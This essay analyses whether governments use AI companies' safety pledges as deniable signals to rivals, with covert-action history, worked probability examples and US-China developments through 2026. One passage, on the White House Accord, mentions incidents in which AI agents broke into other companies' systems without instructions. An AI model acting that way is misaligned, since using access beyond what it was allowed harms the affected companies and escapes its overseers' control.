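Governments have used private people to send deniable signals. In 1967 President Johnson wanted to offer North Vietnam a halt to American bombing if productive talks would follow. Two Frenchmen, Raymond Aubrac and Herbert Marcovitch, carried the message to Hanoi, and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, acted as their link to Washington. Either government could have dismissed the contact as private. In August, American aircraft bombed Hanoi heavily just before the two men were due to return. North Vietnam refused them visas, and by October the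 attempt had failed.

### Why a government might speak through a company

A government may want to know how a rival would respond to an idea before adopting it. Suppose an American company offered to let foreign inspectors watch its largest training runs if Chinese companies did the same. Washington could take up the proposal if Beijing showed interest, and only the company would look naive if Beijing mocked it.

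A government may also signal through a company for domestic political reasons. A president who has promised to beat China in AI would find it awkward to announce limits himself, but he could stay silent and let a company announce them. An H-Diplo/ISSF review of Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* describes a similar motive for covert military intervention. A state hides its role from hawkish citizens who might demand escalation, while other states can still see what it is doing and draw conclusions.

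Deniability also keeps the government's options open. If it later wants the capability the company promised not to build, it can say it never promised anything. A rival knows this, so it has less reason to rely on the signal.

### Secret bombing and open secrets

Carson and Yarhi-Milo's *Covert Communication* (2017) presents cases, such as Richard Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia, which suggest that leaders have used covert action to convey intentions and coerce adversaries. Most earlier research suggested that states could not credibly communicate their intentions this way, because a leader who acts in secret gives up the publicity that makes a threat or promise hard to withdraw.

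The bombing began in March 1969. Nixon hid it from the American public, but the North Vietnamese troops under the bombs knew the aircraft were American. The bombing also cost money and risked a wider war, so it was some evidence of his resolve even without publicity.

A company pledge differs from the bombing in both respects. Everyone can read the pledge, but the rival does not know whether the state is behind it, and a government spends almost nothing when it asks a company to publish one. Carson's work with Yarhi-Milo also concerns resolve, the willingness to fight, and he told E-International Relations that they had explored whether covert retaliation could express it. Their argument therefore implies that a government could conceivably use a company to reassure a rival deniably, but gives little reason to think this would work as well.

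In *Grey is the new black*, Cormac and Aldrich (2018) challenge the usual assumption that a sponsor's role in covert action must be hidden. They argue that plausible deniability has become harder to maintain with changes in technology and the media and the rise of special forces and private military companies. Leaders have responded by embracing implausible deniability, in which observers can largely guess the sponsor but the sponsor never admits it.

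Russia relied on deniability when it seized Crimea in 2014. In March, President Putin said the armed men in unmarked uniforms there were local self-defence forces. Few foreign governments believed him, and in April he acknowledged that Russian servicemen had backed those forces. His denial had still given other governments a reason to hesitate.

Cormac and Aldrich define covert action as unacknowledged interference in other states' affairs. A safety pledge does not fit that definition, but their argument is still relevant. A government that signals to a rival through a company's pledge needs its denial to be slightly implausible, because a rival that fully believed the denial would conclude that the company was speaking for itself.

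### The cost of deniability in numbers

Deniability makes a message weaker evidence of a state's intentions. For comparison, consider a hypothetical message that the state is known to have authorized. If a restrained state would send it with probability 0.8 and an aggressive one with probability 0.2, the message favours restraint by 4 to 1. A rival that initially put the probability of restraint at 0.4 would raise it to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 0.73.

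Now suppose the same words come from a company, and the rival thinks there is only a 30% chance that it speaks for the state. If it speaks for itself, it would say the same thing half the time under either kind of government. The chance of hearing the message is then

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59 under a restrained state, and

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.41 under an aggressive one.

The ratio falls to 0.59/0.41, about 1.4 to 1, and the rival's belief rises only to 0.49.

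| Chance that the company speaks for the state | Chance of the message under a restrained state | Chance under an aggressive state | Ratio | Belief in restraint, starting from 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.4 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 2.1 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 3.3 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.73 |

At 0.9, the state still conveys most of the message and can deny it in public, though hardly anyone would believe the denial. Cormac and Aldrich describe roughly this position.

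A pledge is also weaker evidence about the government if the company would probably have made it anyway. Companies have commercial reasons to promise safety testing, so suppose one would do so 90% of the time without official prompting. With a 30% chance of official backing, the ratio is then 0.87/0.69, or about 1.3 to 1. If the company would make the promise only 10% of the time on its own, the ratio is 0.31/0.13, or about 2.4 to 1. A rival should therefore give the most weight to a pledge that makes little business sense, such as an offer to admit Chinese inspectors.

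### Checking whether a government stands behind a pledge

A foreign government can raise or lower the 30% estimate by checking who convened the pledge, who monitors it, whether officials repeat the promise in their own names, and whether the state's budgets and orders are consistent with it. In August 1967, North Vietnam could make the last of these checks by observing the American bombing.

| Question | White House commitments, 2023 | Chinese commitments, 2024 | Unofficial Geneva talks, 2023 | White House Accord, 2026 |
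|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who convened it? | The president | An industry alliance guided by a ministry | A private mediation group | The president, who also signed |
| Who monitors it? | Nobody was assigned to | No foreign or independent body | Nobody, since there was no joint pledge | Each company's own staff, board and outside auditor |
| Do officials repeat it? | Yes, on safety at home | Yes, in general terms | No | Yes, as self-regulation |
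| Do budgets and orders agree? | On safety at home, but they set no military limit | On safety at home, but they set no military limit | There was no promise to compare | Yes, because the text asks nothing of the state |

President Biden openly convened the seven companies in 2023, so his government could not plausibly deny its involvement in their pledges. His reporting order that October showed that the government was serious about the companies' domestic safety commitments, but it set no limit on the armed forces. That August, the Pentagon had announced its Replicator programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. A Chinese analyst would have had to ignore Replicator to read the White House commitments as a message of military restraint.

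The Chinese commitments of December 2024 are a better candidate for a deniable signal, because the industry ministry guided the alliance but did not sign. Chinese leaders have said similar things. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in September 2026, alongside President Trump at the White House, Xi Jinping said the two countries should keep the development of AI "always under human control". That July, China had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries. It presents the body to the developing world as a way to share AI, which fits the companies' promises on open-source models.

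But Beijing had little need for a deniable channel to say any of this. In November 2024, a month before the companies signed, Xi and Biden agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the agreement. An American official who wanted to know China's position on military AI could read that statement, which was more specific than the companies' text and came from the head of state.

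### Unofficial talks with AI companies

In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had also taken part in two private meetings on AI safety with Chinese experts, held in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organization, convened the talks, and the newspaper reported that the American, British and Chinese governments knew about them.

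Diplomats call unofficial meetings of this kind "track two". They suit deniable signaling because participants can float a proposal, see how the other side reacts and report to their governments, and no government has to admit that it was involved.

A government may know about a meeting without having authorized what people say there. An Anthropic researcher who told a Tsinghua professor that American developers would accept joint tests might have been repeating an official's hint or describing his own hopes. There is no public evidence that any company carried a message from its government at these meetings. Because Tsinghua is a state university and the companies were private, an American listener might reasonably have suspected official instructions more often than a Chinese listener did.

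Official talks followed in Geneva in May 2024. Once two governments can talk directly, they have less reason to pass messages through a company, and each can ask the other whether a company's proposal has official support.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign. Both companies had joined the 2023 commitments.

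The one-page text sets out four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It has an internal team check that the monitoring works, has an outside auditor or evaluator assess it independently, and puts an independent board committee in charge of the process. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies will also meet regularly to set standards.

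Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it or how it would work.

The president signed the text himself, so the state clearly stands behind it, but it promises other countries very little. Its opening lines name the American people and the world as beneficiaries, but it is meant to give confidence to "each company, its customers, and the public". It does not limit how the government may use the models.

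According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), companies must ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That wording might interest a foreign intelligence service, because it would not rule out an agency deliberately using a model to break into a Chinese network. The drafters probably had in mind the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems without instructions, rather than espionage. Restrained and aggressive states would both want to prevent such accidents. With invented numbers like those above, the accord might have a probability of 0.9 under a restrained government and 0.8 under an aggressive one, which would raise a belief of 0.4 that the government is restrained to only 0.43.

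### The president's statements that month

Trump spent much of September rejecting calls to slow AI. In Ireland, after Dario Amodei's essay appeared, he said that "whoever wins AI, wins". On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he called the concerns "a hoax" the same day in a phone call with Nvidia's chief executive.

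The accord does not contradict these statements, because it does not mention slowing down. It makes "every company" responsible for "developing its own technology safely". On the day he signed it, Trump promised to "never stifle" AI and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Read together, the accord and the speeches describe one policy, in which the companies handle safety and the country keeps racing.

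The signatories still disagreed about what they had signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as an accomplishment. The text is compatible with both views because it says the steps may later become laws or regulations. A foreign observer who heard only Amodei might think Washington was moving towards limits on development.

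Sacks had addressed this confusion two weeks earlier. When Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for a slower pace, Sacks told them to "go ahead" and stop pretending they needed "anyone else's permission". If OpenAI slowed down after that, a rival would have good reason to treat it as the company's own decision, because an official had publicly said it was.

### The US–China dialogue after the Shenzhen summit

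While Trump was rejecting guardrails in public, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was discussing them with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. When they met in New York in the week of 21 September, Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg reports that the Chinese commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, although officials had met in Geneva in 2024.

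On 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to develop and manage it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House then said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. On 29 September, the day of the accord, Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that a Chinese spokesperson had confirmed Beijing's interest.

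On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He expected the two governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. The companies have also promised to test models before release. If the governments exchange methods, Chinese officials could ask their American counterparts how the accord's auditors work, rather than guess from company websites.

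Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Trump announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details of their content or timing, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

Bessent's statement is closer to what a rival wants to hear than anything in a company pledge, but its scope is unclear. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". Later in the same interview, he said that "no major military operation" should be launched without a human involved (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the other two.

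The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to ensure AI "remains under human control", with no reference to weapons. Neither government put the military understanding into a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither has explained how anyone would monitor it.

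An oral understanding between governments is easy to disown even when no company is involved. A president can deny it, or say that his Treasury secretary described it loosely. Governments that want deniability can get it from their own officials, so they have less need to use a company.

The evidence from orders and budgets is mixed. On 30 September, the day after the accord, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities. Such a command could keep humans in charge of major operations, so it doesn't contradict the Shenzhen understanding, but it shows that the department means to invest in AI and drones.

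On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so Bessent's department was responsible for both the dialogue and the new restrictions. A Chinese official should probably take this as a deliberate policy of cooperating on accidents while competing on capability. The next test may come in December, when Reuters expects Trump and Xi to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

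### The evidence that governments do this

There is no public proof that any government has used an AI company's pledge as a deniable signal to a rival. The idea is an inference from the literature on covert action, older cases such as the 1967 contact with Hanoi, and officials' role in helping to organize pledges. Officials have a simpler reason to organize them, since pledges can address public concern at home without a new law.

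The events of September 2026 look most like such a signal. On 23 September, Amodei asked the UN Security Council for a global alert system for AI, and within a day news emerged that Bessent had made China a similar proposal. A suspicious diplomat might conclude that Amodei was building support on behalf of the administration, whose president had just rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

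The details make this unlikely. Amodei also wanted a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and systems for governments to verify one another's commitments, which the administration had not proposed. The administration had been in a public fight with his company since February. The summer's incidents had given both men a reason to want faster warnings, which would explain the resemblance just as well. Bessent also did not need a messenger, because he had already spoken to He directly.

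Proof would require something more specific, such as a record of an official telling a company how a foreign government should read its pledge, or a private message drawing the rival's attention to it. Such records usually stay secret for years, and companies have made these pledges only since 2023, so the lack of proof is weaker evidence against such signaling than it would be after thirty years of open archives. The 30% in the worked example still has no measured basis, and the true figure for an ordinary safety pledge may be close to zero.

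### Messages that nobody sent

A rival that looks for hidden messages will sometimes find one where there is none. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the KGB officer Aleksandr Feklisov met John Scali, an American television reporter, in Washington. Scali told the State Department that Feklisov had suggested the Soviet Union would remove its missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. President Kennedy's advisers took this as an offer from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Soviet records studied after the Cold War suggest that Moscow had not authorized it, and each man later said the other had proposed the deal. The mistake did little harm, because a letter from Khrushchev himself arrived the same evening and suggested a similar deal.

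A company pledge may come with no such letter. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 90% chance that a company speaks for its government, when 30% would be more accurate. A pledge then raises the rival's estimate of the chance of restraint from 40% to 69%, whereas the more accurate figure would raise it only to 49%. The rival may therefore lower its guard because of a promise the government never made. If the government then buys the same capability from another supplier, the rival may feel deceived, although nobody lied to it.

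If the company refuses to pledge, the same error makes the rival's belief in restraint fall too far, to about 0.17 instead of 0.32. Withdrawing a pledge can cause similar alarm. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, a foreign analyst who assumed that Washington controlled the company could easily have concluded that the government had ordered American developers to speed up.

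American readers are probably more tempted than Chinese readers to treat the other country's company pledges as government signals, because Chinese ministries do guide industry bodies. An official in Washington who assumes that every Chinese company speaks for Beijing might mistake one firm's change of safety policy for a change of national strategy. The incident channel could help if the two governments used it to ask about puzzling company announcements as well as accidents. A government could still lie in its answer, but the false statement would be its own rather than a company's.
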